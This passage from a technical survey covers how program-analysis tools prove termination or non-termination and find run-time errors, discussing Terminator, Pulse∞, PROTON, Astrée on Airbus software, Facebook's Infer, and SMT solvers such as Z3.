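For the loop that lowers x or y, the set consists of x and y. Whenever the program returns to the top of the loop, after any number of passes and not just one, either x must have been positive and fallen, or y must have been positive and fallen. If the branch that lowers x ran at least once in between, x has fallen, because nothing in the loop raises x. Otherwise, every pass lowered y.

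Checking only single passes would not be enough. Suppose one branch subtracts 1 from x and adds 1 to y, while the other does the reverse. Every pass lowers one of the variables, but a user who alternates between the branches can keep the loop going from (5, 5) to (4, 6) and back forever. Neither variable is lower after two passes, so the termination argument correctly fails for this loop.

Let R be the relation that links each state to its possible next states. Its transitive closure R<sup>+</sup> links each state to all possible later states. Each ranking function defines a relation T<sub>i</sub>, which contains the pairs of states where the function's value is lower in the second state than in the first. The program terminates if R<sup>+</sup>, restricted to states the program can reach, lies inside the union T<sub>1</sub> ∪ ... ∪ T<sub>n</sub>.

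Ramsey's theorem justifies this method. An endless run would contain infinitely many states, and each pair of them could be coloured according to which ranking function fell between them. Because there are only finitely many colours, Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite set of these states in which every pair has the same colour. One ranking function would then fall from each state in the set to the next forever, which is impossible. Hurd, in *Proof Pearl*, formalised Terminator's analysis in higher-order logic and verified that a program terminates whenever the analysis succeeds on it.

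Terminator finds the set by trial and error:

1. It starts with no ranking functions at all.
2. It searches for a stretch of execution that the present set does not cover. If it can prove that there is none, the program terminates.
3. If it finds one, it extracts the path that leads to the loop and the cycle of instructions that the program might repeat. It treats the cycle as a small program and looks for a linear ranking function for it.
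4. If there is such a function, Terminator adds it to the set and searches again. If not, it reports the path as a possible fault.

On the loop that lowers x or y, the search might first return the cycle that only lowers y, whose ranking function is y. With y in the set, the next search finds a pass in which the user chose a larger y, and the ranking function for that cycle is x. With both in the set, the search finds nothing more. Terminator never needs to discover that x takes priority over y. It can also make poor guesses, because an unnecessary ranking function in the set does no harm.

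This approach makes the argument easier to find but harder to check. Terminator checks it by rewriting the program so that it saves a copy of its variables at some arbitrary moment, then compares the saved values with the current ones each time it returns to the top of the loop. If no function in the set has fallen, the program enters an error state. The set is valid exactly when no run can reach that state. Software checkers for this kind of question already existed, but the question is also undecidable, so the check may never finish.

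The checkers cannot prove termination directly because they simplify a program by merging many states into one. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006), in *Terminator*, point out that merging nearly always creates a loop that the original program does not have. For example, a countdown from 1,000 visits each number once, but after merging all positive numbers into "x is positive", that state leads back to itself. Terminator avoids this by simplifying descriptions of how two states compare, instead of the states themselves, which keeps the fact that x has fallen.

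Terminator could also handle recursion and pointers. One test program contained Ackermann's function, which makes nested calls to itself and grows extremely fast, inside a loop with pointers whose targets can change. When Cook and his co-authors removed the line that decreases the function's first argument, the proof failed and Terminator returned a path that cycles through the recursion.

### Terminator's results on Windows drivers

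Cook and his colleagues connected Terminator to Static Driver Verifier, Microsoft's tool for finding other kinds of faults in drivers. They ran Terminator on the 23 standard drivers that Microsoft used to test that tool, each about 1,000 to 35,000 lines long. The operating system calls between 5 and 10 routines in each driver, and the task was to prove that these routines always return.

Cook and colleagues list 73 reports of possible non-termination. Windows developers confirmed eight as real bugs, in seven drivers, and the other 65 were false alarms. Terminator reported no problems in seven other drivers. One of the confirmed bugs was the serial port loop, for which Terminator returned a path of 2,531 steps from the start of the program into the loop.

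The analysis took between 5 seconds and 70 minutes for each of twenty drivers, and between 32 and 44 hours for each of the other three. Almost all of that time went into checking termination arguments rather than finding them.

Terminator raised eight false alarms for every real bug, which would be tiresome in daily use, but Cook and colleagues report that driver developers could easily recognise most of them. The false alarms had only a few causes. Most came from loops that walk along linked lists, and others came from operations on individual bits, which Terminator described too coarsely. Undecidability did not make these particular loops hard to analyse, and a better model of memory could remove many of the alarms.

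### Proving that a loop can run forever

To prove that a program can run forever, a tool can look for a recurrent set, since a failed termination proof does not show this. A recurrent set is a set of states in which the loop condition always holds. The program can reach at least one of these states, and from each of them a pass through the loop can lead to a state in the set. If the loop is deterministic, the program cannot leave the set once it enters. If users supply input during the loop, some inputs must keep the program in the set. The closed sets of configurations for busy beaver machines rest on the same idea.

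The loop that triples x and doubles y can run forever without repeating a state if we weaken its condition from 0 < x < y to x < y. The new condition holds in every state where x is negative and y is 0 or positive. Tripling x keeps it negative, and doubling y never makes it negative, so the loop never leaves these states. For example, a run that starts with x = −1 and y = 1 continues through (−3, 2), (−9, 4) and so on.

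The simplest recurrent set is a single state that returns to itself. *PROTON* (Metta, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop that runs while i < 10 and adds 1 to i unless i is 3. If i starts at 3 or below, it reaches 3 and the loop never ends. If i starts at 4 or above, the loop terminates, and 10 − i is a ranking function while it runs. Some tools infer conditions on the input that guarantee termination. *ReFuncTion* (Moussaoui Remil and Urban, 2026) describes one that uses abstract interpretation to infer these conditions, along with ranking functions that have different formulas for different cases.

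Researchers have also proved non-termination in much larger bodies of software than Terminator's drivers. Vanegue, Villard and colleagues at Bloomberg, Meta and two London universities applied their tool Pulse<sup>∞</sup> to more than 100 million lines of open-source and proprietary code in C, C++ and Hack, a language developed at Meta (*Non-Termination Proving*, 2025). They found over 30 previously unknown issues. Pulse<sup>∞</sup> can work on this scale because it analyses a program piece by piece and then combines the results.

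Pulse<sup>∞</sup> also differs from Terminator in which answers it can guarantee. Terminator's analysis covers every behaviour the program might have and possibly some it cannot, so its proofs of termination are sound but its alarms may be false. Pulse<sup>∞</sup> covers only behaviours that can occur, so its proofs of non-termination are sound, but it may miss endless loops. It is therefore unknown how many others the 100 million lines contain beyond the 30 issues.

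### AProVE, UAutomizer and PROTON

The top three tools in the termination category of the 2026 SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, take quite different approaches to analyzing C programs. PROTON came first, UAutomizer second and AProVE third.

AProVE translates the problem into simpler ones, in steps that Lommen and Giesl describe. A compiler first turns the C program into LLVM code, a simpler language that many compilers use internally. AProVE then runs this code on symbols instead of particular values and builds a graph that represents all possible runs, including what they do to memory. From the graph it can extract a program with only integer variables, and it passes that program to two other tools, KoAT to prove termination and LoAT to prove non-termination.

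KoAT uses ranking functions, but for some loops it also calculates a formula for the variables' values after n passes. In the loop that triples x and doubles y, these values are 3<sup>n</sup>x and 2<sup>n</sup>y, so the loop runs forever only if 3<sup>n</sup>x < 2<sup>n</sup>y for every n. Because x is positive and 3<sup>n</sup> grows faster than 2<sup>n</sup>, the inequality eventually fails. Lommen and Giesl report that UAutomizer could not prove termination for this loop.

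UAutomizer works with automata over program statements (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). It treats the program as the set of all statement sequences that might run. It picks one endless sequence and looks for a reason why the program cannot follow it forever, such as a ranking function. It then builds an automaton that recognises every sequence ruled out by the same reason, removes those sequences, and picks another from what is left. If no endless sequence is left, the program terminates. Like Terminator, UAutomizer learns from one path at a time, but it does not have to check a set of ranking functions against the whole transitive closure.

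PROTON concentrates on non-termination. It rewrites each loop so that the program saves its variables at an arbitrary moment and raises an error if exactly the same values return. Terminator used almost the same technique to check for progress. PROTON then calls CBMC, a program that unrolls loops a limited number of times and turns the result into a logical formula. If a solver finds values that trigger the error, the program can repeat a state and so run forever.

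In the 2024 competition, PROTON allowed up to 1,000 passes and two minutes for this search. It correctly identified 627 of 818 non-terminating programs. Metta and colleagues mention one program that it missed because the first repetition comes only after 2<sup>32</sup> (about four billion) passes. PROTON also skipped loops that modify arrays, because it would have had to save every element.

If PROTON finds no repeated state, it uses a separate test before it answers "terminates". Metta and colleagues call this test "high confidence, but unsound", and Lommen and Giesl found loops for which it gives the wrong answer. PROTON correctly answers "terminates" for the loop with the condition 0 < x < y, but it gives the same answer when the condition is only x < y, even though UAutomizer proves that this loop can run forever. A user who only wants to find likely bugs may accept occasional errors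 like this, but they would be a serious problem for someone who needs proof that a driver always returns.

### Where the methods fail

Linked lists caused most of Terminator's false alarms because a loop that walks along a list need not change any number. In C, such a loop follows a pointer from each element to the next until it reaches a special value that marks the end. The natural ranking function is the number of elements still ahead, but the program does not store this number. The tool must also prove that the list has an end, since the loop would run forever if the last element pointed back to the first.

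*Automatic Termination Proofs for Programs with Shape-Shifting Heaps* (Berdine, Cook and colleagues, 2006) addresses this problem with separation logic, a logic for describing separate pieces of memory. The analysis tracks how deep each piece is, which supplies the missing number. It is only as good as its description of memory. For instance, knowing the length of a list is not enough if its elements contain other lists and termination depends on their lengths. People can sometimes supply the numbers themselves. The Windows drivers also used the operating system's queues and stacks, and Terminator raised no false alarms about these because its model of the system already recorded their sizes as ordinary numbers.

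A tool that treats machine integers as unbounded can wrongly conclude that a program terminates. For example, a program might start with x = 10 and repeatedly subtract 2<sup>32</sup> while x is greater than 9. With unbounded integers, it stops after one pass. But 32-bit unsigned integers wrap around after 2<sup>32</sup> − 1, so the subtraction leaves x unchanged and the program never stops.

Multiplying variables takes a loop outside the linear methods. A prover can treat the product as an arbitrary unknown number. The proof is still sound if it succeeds, but the lost information often makes it fail. AProVE can do better when the variables don't depend on each other in a circle. One of Lommen and Giesl's examples has three variables:

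```
while y - x*x > 0 and x > 0:
    x := 4*x
    y := 9*y - 8*z*z*z
```

The variable z never changes. After n passes, x has become 4<sup>n</sup>x, and y has become 9<sup>n</sup>(y − z<sup>3</sup>) + z<sup>3</sup>. To run forever, the loop would need

−16<sup>n</sup>x<sup>2</sup> + 9<sup>n</sup>(y − z<sup>3</sup>) + z<sup>3</sup> > 0

for every n. The term with 16<sup>n</sup> eventually outweighs the others and it is negative, so the loop stops whatever the starting values are. The restriction against circular dependence is less severe than it sounds. Of 1,511 polynomial loops that researchers extracted from a standard collection of termination problems, only 26 violated it. The method also limits how a variable may occur in its own update, however, and the last step may require solving an equation or inequality over the integers that no algorithm can handle in general.

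The loop in the Collatz problem looks much simpler. Its updates, x/2 and 3x + 1, are both linear, but which one runs depends on whether x is even.

Terminator's approach has difficulty with one of the shortest cycles, an odd number followed by an even one. The two steps turn x into (3x + 1)/2, which is larger than x, so no linear ranking function exists. The cycle still cannot repeat forever, because each repetition shortens the run of 1s at the end of x in binary by one. Starting from 7 (111 in binary), it leads to 11 (1011), 17 (10001) and 26 (11010), where it stops because 26 is even. The number of 1s at the end of x is therefore a ranking function for this cycle, but the program can combine odd and even steps in infinitely many other ways, and nobody has found a finite set of ranking functions that provably covers them all.

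If the Collatz loop always terminates, the number of iterations remaining is a ranking function for it. Every terminating program that takes no further input has a ranking function of this kind. This function does not help prove that the Collatz loop terminates, because showing that the number is finite for every x is the Collatz problem itself.

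## Checking flight software and phone apps for errors without running them

A program that always terminates can still have run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or computing a number too large for the space reserved for it. Whether a program can ever have such an error is undecidable, which follows from Rice's theorem if we count a crash as a kind of output.

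A static analyser looks for such errors in the text of a program without running it. Many use abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s.

### Running a loop on intervals

The simplest kind of abstract interpretation replaces the value of each variable with an interval that contains it. Consider this program:

```
i := 0
k := 0
while i < 100:
    i := i + 1
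    k := k + 1
read cell k of an array with cells 0 to 100
```

Both variables count to 100, so the last line reads a cell that exists. To prove this, the analysis needs intervals that contain every value i and k can have at the top of the loop, just before the test. It starts with [0, 0] for both. One pass turns 0 into 1, so it enlarges the intervals to [0, 1], and then it tries another pass:

| Round | Interval for i | Interval for k |
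|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 100 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

The interval for i stops growing at 100, because the test lets only values up to 99 into the loop. But the test does not check k, and two separate intervals cannot record that i and k are always equal. They allow i to be 5 while k is 100, and another pass would then raise k to 101. The interval for k therefore grows forever, although the program leaves the loop after 100 passes.

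Widening guarantees that the analysis ends. If a bound has moved since the previous round, widening pushes it to infinity, which can happen only once per bound. After round 1, both upper bounds have moved from 0 to 1, so both intervals become [0, ∞). Another round produces no value outside them, so they form a loop invariant.

The new interval for i is much wider than necessary, so the analysis narrows it by running one more pass from the widened intervals and keeping the result. The test cuts i down to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the starting value gives [0, 100]. Narrowing is safe because every value at the top of the loop is either the starting value or the result of a pass that began inside the invariant. It doesn't tighten the interval for k, because no test limits k.

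After the loop, i must be exactly 100, but the analysis has established only that k is at least 0. It therefore warns that the last line may read outside the array, which is a false alarm.

The analysis cannot miss an error, because its intervals include every value that can occur in any run. They may also include values that never occur, which is why computer scientists call this over-approximation. A report of "no error" is trustworthy, but an alarm means only that the analysis could not rule out an error.

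A more detailed description can remove the alarm. Octagons also record bounds on the sum and difference of two variables, and are named after the shape the bounds form in the plane. For this program they include k − i = 0, which holds at the start and after every pass. Since i is 100 after the loop, k must be 100 too. Intervals and octagons are each called an abstract domain, as is any other kind of description used this way.

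### Astrée and the Airbus control programs

In November 2001, the Cousots and their colleagues in Paris began to build Astrée, an analyser meant to prove that control software written in C has no run-time errors. Two years later it did so for the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, according to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC, without a single false alarm. Airbus put Astrée to work on the A380's control software at the end of 2004, a few months before that aircraft first flew. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* (2005), give results for three sizes of program:

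| Lines of code | Time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 46 minutes | 0 |
| 226,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 0 |
| 400,000 | 11 hours 48 minutes | 0 |

Even a low rate of false alarms would have been too high. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a program's basic operations, according to the École Normale Supérieure. At a rate of 1%, a program with 100,000 operations would still leave engineers with 1,000 alarms to investigate by hand, any of which might be real.

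Astrée's developers made the task easier by excluding programs that request memory while running or call themselves without limit, which safety-critical code avoids anyway. The programs it accepts therefore rarely contain the linked lists that caused most of Terminator's false alarms. The developers then started with intervals and added new domains until the remaining false alarms disappeared.

Digital filters show why this took more than computing power. A filter smooths a signal by calculating each output from recent inputs and its own last two outputs. In an example on the project's page, the earlier outputs contribute 1.5x − 0.7y, where x is the last output and y is the one before. If the inputs are left out and x and y both lie between −1 and 1, calculating with intervals gives bounds of ±2.2 for the next output, ±4 for the one after, and ±7.54 for the third. The real outputs decay toward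 zero. From x = y = 1, for instance, they continue with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.19.

Starting with larger intervals would not help. Each pass rotates the points (x, y) and moves them inward a little, and when a rectangle turns, a corner sticks out. An ellipse of the right shape has no such problem. Let

Q = x<sup>2</sup> − 1.5xy + 0.7y<sup>2</sup>.

A pass replaces (x, y) with (1.5x − 0.7y, x), and multiplying out shows that the new Q is 0.7 times the old one. So a point inside the ellipse Q ≤ c stays inside it. Inputs can move points outward, but only by a limited amount, so a large enough ellipse still contains them all. After allowing for inputs and rounding errors, Astrée proves that this filter's output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05, which rules out overflow.

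Cousot and colleagues point out that a user could not have removed the false alarm by supplying the correct bounds, because values within those intervals can fall outside them after a pass. A tool that learns from failed attempts, as Terminator does, would have had to derive ellipses from a finite list of failures.

Another domain handles rounding errors that build up over time by using the fact that flight time is limited. In one example, the system runs for at most 3.6 million clock ticks, and Astrée shows that a variable fed with inputs between −20 and 20 stays between −30.72 and 30.72.

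Astrée is precise only where precision is necessary. Using octagons for thousands of variables at once would take too long, so Astrée applies them to small groups, usually of three or four variables. Its widening tries a list of preset thresholds before jumping to infinity. In one example, a program limits how fast a signal can change, and its output always stays between −128 and 128. Astrée proves only that the output stays between −261 and 261, but this is enough to rule out an error.

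The zeros in the table are results obtained after adapting the analyser to the programs. According to Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, the developers must first specialise it to a family of programs, and its users must then tune it to each program. The first run usually leaves a few false alarms. Moving to another family can mean starting much of this work again. A successor, AstréeA, handles avionics software in which several processes run at once. According to *INS*, a project description from the French research funding agency ANR, it could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines after four years of work, but with many alarms.

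### Infer and code review at Facebook

A crash in a phone app is rarely dangerous, and programmers at Facebook, now Meta, submit thousands of code changes a day. The company's analyser, Infer, is therefore designed to report bugs quickly enough for programmers to fix them, even if that means missing some.

Infer is fast because it analyses each procedure separately. It summarises what the procedure needs from memory when it starts and what it leaves there when it finishes, then uses that summary wherever other code calls the procedure. When the code changes, Infer can reuse the summaries of unaffected procedures. It can still find errors that involve several procedures. In the encryption library OpenSSL, it found a pointer that could be null (point to nothing) when the program used it. The explanation of this error had 61 steps and included several nested calls.

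In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) describe how the company first ran Infer every night on the whole Android app. The Infer team picked 20 to 30 issues and assigned each to the programmer who seemed best placed to fix it. Programmers fixed almost none of them, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. The team then ran the same analysis on each code change when it was submitted for review, and posted the results as comments. Programmers fixed over 70% of the issues reported this way. An undated Facebook engineering post puts the figure at around 80%.

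Facebook's programmers gave two reasons why error reports are more useful during code review than in a nightly list. During review, the programmer is already thinking about the code, whereas a later report interrupts other work. The report also reaches the person who has just made the change. With a nightly list, whoever wrote the faulty code might have left the company.

This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly run produced only a few dozen assigned reports, and they concerned old code, which programmers may have hesitated to change because it seemed to work. Still, a rise from almost nothing to 70% is large, and it did not come from better mathematics.

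A high fix rate does not show how many bugs Infer misses. Distefano and colleagues make no claims about that number, because nobody can count unknown bugs, but they track missed bugs that come to light later, for example through crashes on users' phones. They tolerate more false alarms for some kinds of bug, such as security flaws. For RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for conflicts between simultaneous memory accesses, they accepted a fix rate of about 50% because these conflicts are hard to find by other means. RacerD's developers originally hoped to prove programs free of such conflicts, but settled for proving that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real ones.

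### Newer results

Infer 1.3.0, released in May 2026, dropped the tool's original memory analysis in favour of a newer one called Pulse. Pulse treats loops in almost the opposite way to Astrée. Vanegue and colleagues explain that Pulse's "widening" stops after a fixed number of passes, three by default, and keeps the states it has reached. Pulse always finishes this way, but it can miss an error that first occurs on a later pass. In a test on programs with endless loops, three passes were enough to find 14 of the 15 bugs found with 20. This fits the idea that most bugs show up within a few passes, though 15 is a small sample.

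Pulse<sup>∞</sup>, the version of Pulse that looks for non-termination, also depends heavily on assumptions. Its method excludes false alarms in theory, but Vanegue and colleagues counted about 200 in open-source code, compared with fewer than 40 bugs. They attribute the false alarms to causes such as library functions that the tool could not analyse. A simpler check for endless recursion did better at Meta, where it ran during code review for several weeks and stopped tens of faulty functions with virtually no false alarms.

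Infer looks much weaker outside the code and working routine it was built for. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran three versions of Infer and two other analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half with a known security flaw and half with the flaw repaired. They measured how often a flawed snapshot drew more alarms than a repaired one, counting ties as half. Every tool scored between 49.5% and 52.6%, close to chance. In the cases they examined closely, only 2 of Infer's 620 alarms touched a line that the repair had changed. The scores partly reflect failed builds, which often counted as "no fault found", and many of the flaws may be of kinds that Infer does not look for. Even so, they show that a high fix rate at one company is a poor guide to how many known flaws a tool would find elsewhere.

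Sound analysis has spread slowly. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, a report by Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues on an October 2025 seminar, calls it indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems but describes little industrial use elsewhere. One obstacle is that users cannot easily tell why an alarm occurred. A discussion group at the seminar wondered whether, when widening is the cause, the user could do more than write "tool, try harder here" into the program.

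Another group suggested that language models could propose hints for computationally demanding analyses. A conventional analyser would then check the hints, so the result would stay sound. *Memoir* (2026) presents a language-model system that instead recognises false alarms by their similarity to earlier ones. It could save people much work, but if it dismisses a real error, the combined system is no longer sound.

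### Do these tools answer an easier question?

Because the problem is undecidable, every static analyser has to weaken the question in some way. Astrée does so by giving up on most programs rather than by giving vaguer answers. Cousot (2007) recommends restricting the family of programs so that the analysis can be adapted to it. If the assumptions about the sensors and the hardware are correct, Astrée's proof that the A340 program has no run-time errors is as conclusive as an infallible oracle's answer would be. The proof does not show that the program steers the aircraft properly, but Astrée's developers never set out to prove this.

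The objection applies better to Infer. Its users learn about some errors worth fixing, but almost nothing when Infer reports none. Undecidability does not require the analysis to be this weak, since no theorem requires an analyser to stop after three passes or finish within 15 minutes. Many of the bugs that Infer misses are probably ordinary ones that a slower analysis or better descriptions of library functions would reveal.

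For every error-free program, there is also some analysis that would raise no false alarms. The states that the program can reach form a closed set that contains no error, like the sets used to prove that busy beaver machines run forever. The hard part is describing this set, or a somewhat larger one, in a form that a tool can check. For filters, someone had to think of describing it with ellipses. A stronger reasoner might find equally good descriptions for the linked lists and parallel processes that still cause false alarms.

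## Solving logical constraints with quantifiers and integer multiplication

Program analysers often reduce their work to a question about a logical formula, as PROTON does when it looks for endless loops. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver tries to decide whether a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data can be made true. To prove that a program always has some property, a tool generates a formula that describes a violation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no violation is possible.

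### Clause learning

The simplest formulas contain only variables that are true or false. Deciding whether some choice of values makes such a formula true is the propositional satisfiability problem, or SAT. SAT is decidable because n variables have only 2<sup>n</sup> combinations of values to check. It is also NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast on every formula would give fast algorithms for a huge range of other search problems. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists.

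SAT solvers do well on many large formulas anyway, mainly because they learn from failed guesses. They work on a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its parts to be true. Suppose a long formula includes these three:

1. not A, or not C, or D
2. not C, or E
3. not D, or not E

The solver guesses that A is true, then B, then C. Clause 1 now forces D to be true and clause 2 forces E to be true, but clause 3 forbids both at once. The solver traces D back to A and C, and E back to C alone, so A and C cannot both be true. It adds "not A, or not C" as a new clause. The conflict did not depend on B, so the solver drops that guess as well, returns to the point where it had guessed only A, and concludes that C is false.

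If there had been 20 irrelevant guesses between A and C, a search that only undid its latest guess could have hit the same conflict about a million times, once for each combination of their values. The learned clause rules out all of these repeats at once. Learned clauses follow from the formula, so adding them never changes the answer. If the solver reaches a conflict that depends on no guess, the formula is unsatisfiable, and the list of learned clauses serves as a certificate.

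### Adding arithmetic and arrays

An SMT solver runs the same search, but its true-or-false variables can stand for statements such as x < 0. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, follow Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, through this formula:

x < 0, and y < 0, and (x + y > 0 or xy < 0)

The SAT part treats the four comparisons as unrelated variables. The first two must be true. The SAT part then tries setting x + y > 0 to true, and the arithmetic part rejects this because two negative numbers have a negative sum. So x + y > 0 must be false, which means xy < 0 must be true. The arithmetic part rejects that too, because two negative numbers have a positive product. There are no choices left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

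Solvers use a different procedure for each kind of data. For linear arithmetic, they use the simplex method, whose solutions can include fractions. If it gives a whole-number variable x the value 2.5, the solver tries x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately. For arrays, the main rule is that after a program writes v to cell i, reading cell i gives v and reading any other cell gives its old value. If a formula requires two arrays to differ, the solver names a cell where they differ, as *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026) describes.

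The procedures also have to exchange equalities. For example, the constraints x ≤ y, y ≤ x and f(x) ≠ f(y) contradict each other. Here f is an uninterpreted function, which means the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The first two constraints are consistent together, and the third is consistent on its own, so the solver finds the contradiction only when the arithmetic procedure passes x = y to the procedure that handles f.

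All of these theories and their usual combinations are decidable as long as the formula contains no quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"). The same is true of machine integers with a fixed number of bits. Multiplication of real-number variables is decidable too, although the known general methods can be extremely slow. Program verification often needs to combine quantifiers with functions and arithmetic, or to multiply integer variables, and either makes the problem undecidable.

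### Choosing instances of a general statement

Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, which checks programs in the language Rust, let programmers state what their code should do and then use an SMT solver to prove it. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, give the example of a Verus function that computes an upper bound for the numbers in a list a:

```
ub := 0
for i from 0 to length(a) - 1:
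    if a[i] > ub:  ub := a[i]
```

The programmer has to supply the loop invariant, which is that ub is at least as large as every element seen so far. To check that a pass through the loop preserves it, Verus asks the solver whether the following can all be true:

- 0 ≤ i < length(a)
- For every j with 0 ≤ j < i, a[j] ≤ ub.
- The new bound is the larger of ub and a[i].
- There is a j with 0 ≤ j < i + 1 for which a[j] is greater than the new bound.

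Such a formula is called a verification condition. The real one is about 6,000 lines long because Verus adds general facts about lists and other standard data.

The solver first gives the j in the last line a name, k. The second line is harder to use because it makes a statement about infinitely many values of j, and the solver has to choose which of them to consider. Verus therefore attaches a pattern to it, here a[j]. Whenever an expression of that form turns up in the formula, the solver adds the corresponding instance of the general statement. The expression a[k] matches, so the solver adds "if 0 ≤ k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub". (The expression a[i] matches too, but its instance is useless.)

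The rest of the proof needs no quantifiers. If k < i, then a[k] is at most ub, which is at most the new bound. Otherwise, since k is a whole number below i + 1, k = i, and a[i] is also at most the new bound. Both cases contradict the last line, so the invariant holds after the pass.

Patterns can also start a process that never ends. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use these three statements:

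- f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, with the pattern f(x)
- f(0) > 0
- f(3) < 0

The expression f(0) matches the pattern and produces f(1) > f(0). This contains the new expression f(1), which produces f(2) > f(1), and that leads to f(3) > f(2). Now f(3) must be positive, which contradicts the third statement. Without the third statement there is no contradiction, and the solver would go on to f(4), f(5) and so on forever.

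Solvers therefore limit the depth of such chains. Expressions in the original formula have depth 0, f(1) has depth 1, and f(2) has depth 2. If the solver finds no contradiction within the limit, it returns "unknown". A limit of 3 is enough here, but if the third statement were f(100) < 0, the solver would return "unknown" at that limit even though the proof is equally simple.

A second method uses candidate models. Suppose the constraints are f(3) = 7 and f(x) > 2 for every x. The solver starts with any function that satisfies the quantifier-free part, f(3) = 7, such as one that is 0 everywhere else. It then searches for an x that violates f(x) > 2. It might find x = 0 and add the instance f(0) > 2. The next candidate might keep f(3) = 7 and have the value 3 everywhere else. No x violates the constraint for this function, so the solver can answer "satisfiable". Pattern matching would have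 considered only f(3) and returned "unknown".

*From MBQI to Enumerative Instantiation and Back* (Dančo, Hozzová and Janota, 2025) notes that pattern matching can miss proofs but often succeeds on verification conditions, while the model-based method is guaranteed to work in certain cases. Program verifiers usually switch the model-based method off because it performs poorly on formulas with thousands of quantifiers.

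Unsatisfiability is semi-decidable for formulas with quantifiers and uninterpreted functions but no arithmetic, because going through all possible instances will eventually expose any contradiction. Once integer arithmetic is added, no method can find every contradiction.

### Multiplying integers

For quantifier-free formulas that multiply integer variables, satisfiability is easier to establish than unsatisfiability. A program can try every combination of integer values in turn and will eventually find a solution if there is one. No algorithm can recognise every unsatisfiable formula, because combining it with this search would decide whether any given polynomial equation has an integer solution, which is impossible.

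One practical method is to limit the size of the numbers and translate the problem into bits. Consider

x<sup>3</sup> + y<sup>3</sup> + z<sup>3</sup> = 79.

With seven bits, each variable can range from −64 to 63. Multiplication becomes a fixed pattern of logical operations on the bits, as in long multiplication by hand, and a SAT solver can decide whether the range contains a solution. It does, because 35<sup>3</sup> − 33<sup>3</sup> − 19<sup>3</sup> = 42,875 − 35,937 − 6,859 = 79. Six bits would be too few for this solution, since they only cover −32 to 31. When a search fails, the solver can widen the range and try again, but repeating this can never prove that there is no solution at all.

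Another method is to let the variables take real values. If there is no real solution, there is no integer solution either. For instance, x<sup>2</sup> ≤ x and x ≥ 2 contradict each other over the reals, because the first holds only between 0 and 1. But the equation with the three cubes has infinitely many real solutions, such as y = z = 0 with x the cube root of 79, and these don't show whether an integer solution exists.

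Incremental linearization keeps the integers and removes the multiplication. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026), in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, show how it handles x<sup>2</sup> ≤ x and x ≥ 2:

1. The solver replaces x<sup>2</sup> with a new variable p, which leaves the linear problem p ≤ x and x ≥ 2.
2. A linear solver finds x = 2 and p = 1. This is wrong, because 2<sup>2</sup> is 4.
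3. The solver adds a true linear statement that excludes the error: if x ≥ 2, then p ≥ 2x.
4. Now 2x ≤ p ≤ x, so x ≤ 0, which contradicts x ≥ 2. The problem has no solution.

The added statement is true because multiplying x by itself gives at least 2x when x is at least 2. It excludes a wrong value at one point but also restricts p for every larger x, and the method depends on finding statements with such a wide effect. Earlier versions had trouble with cubes and higher powers, and Dančo and his co-authors devised better bounds for these. Their solver, qfn2l, solved the equation for 79 in about 20 seconds, while four established solvers failed within three minutes. They also compared the solvers on a standard collection, with the same time limit:

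| Solver | Solved, of all 25,444 problems | Solved, of 1,100 number-theory problems |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 19,205 | 118 |
| MathSAT | 16,377 | 171 |
| Yices | 15,853 | 119 |
| qfn2l | 14,086 | 586 |
| cvc5 | 12,996 | 157 |

One family of bounds more than tripled the best previous result on the number-theory problems. On the whole collection, qfn2l does worse than three of its competitors. Dančo and colleagues attribute this partly to large problems with small solutions, which can be found quickly by translating the problems into bits. The collection includes 2,409 problems named after the termination prover AProVE, and Z3 solved 97% of them.

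When the solvers succeeded on the number-theory problems, it was almost always by finding a solution rather than by proving that none existed. Each solver proved that there was no solution in only 7 of the 1,100 cases.

### Program verifiers and Amazon's access policies

Shah and colleagues tested several solvers on 21,531 verification conditions from projects in Verus, Dafny and F\*, another language for verified programs. Z3 solved 99.8% of the Verus conditions and about 98% of the others within 60 seconds. These rates reflect the programmers' work as well as Z3's, because programmers had already verified all these projects with Z3. When Z3 fails on a condition, the programmer adds a hint or restructures the code until Z3 succeeds, so the collection leaves out the earlier failures.

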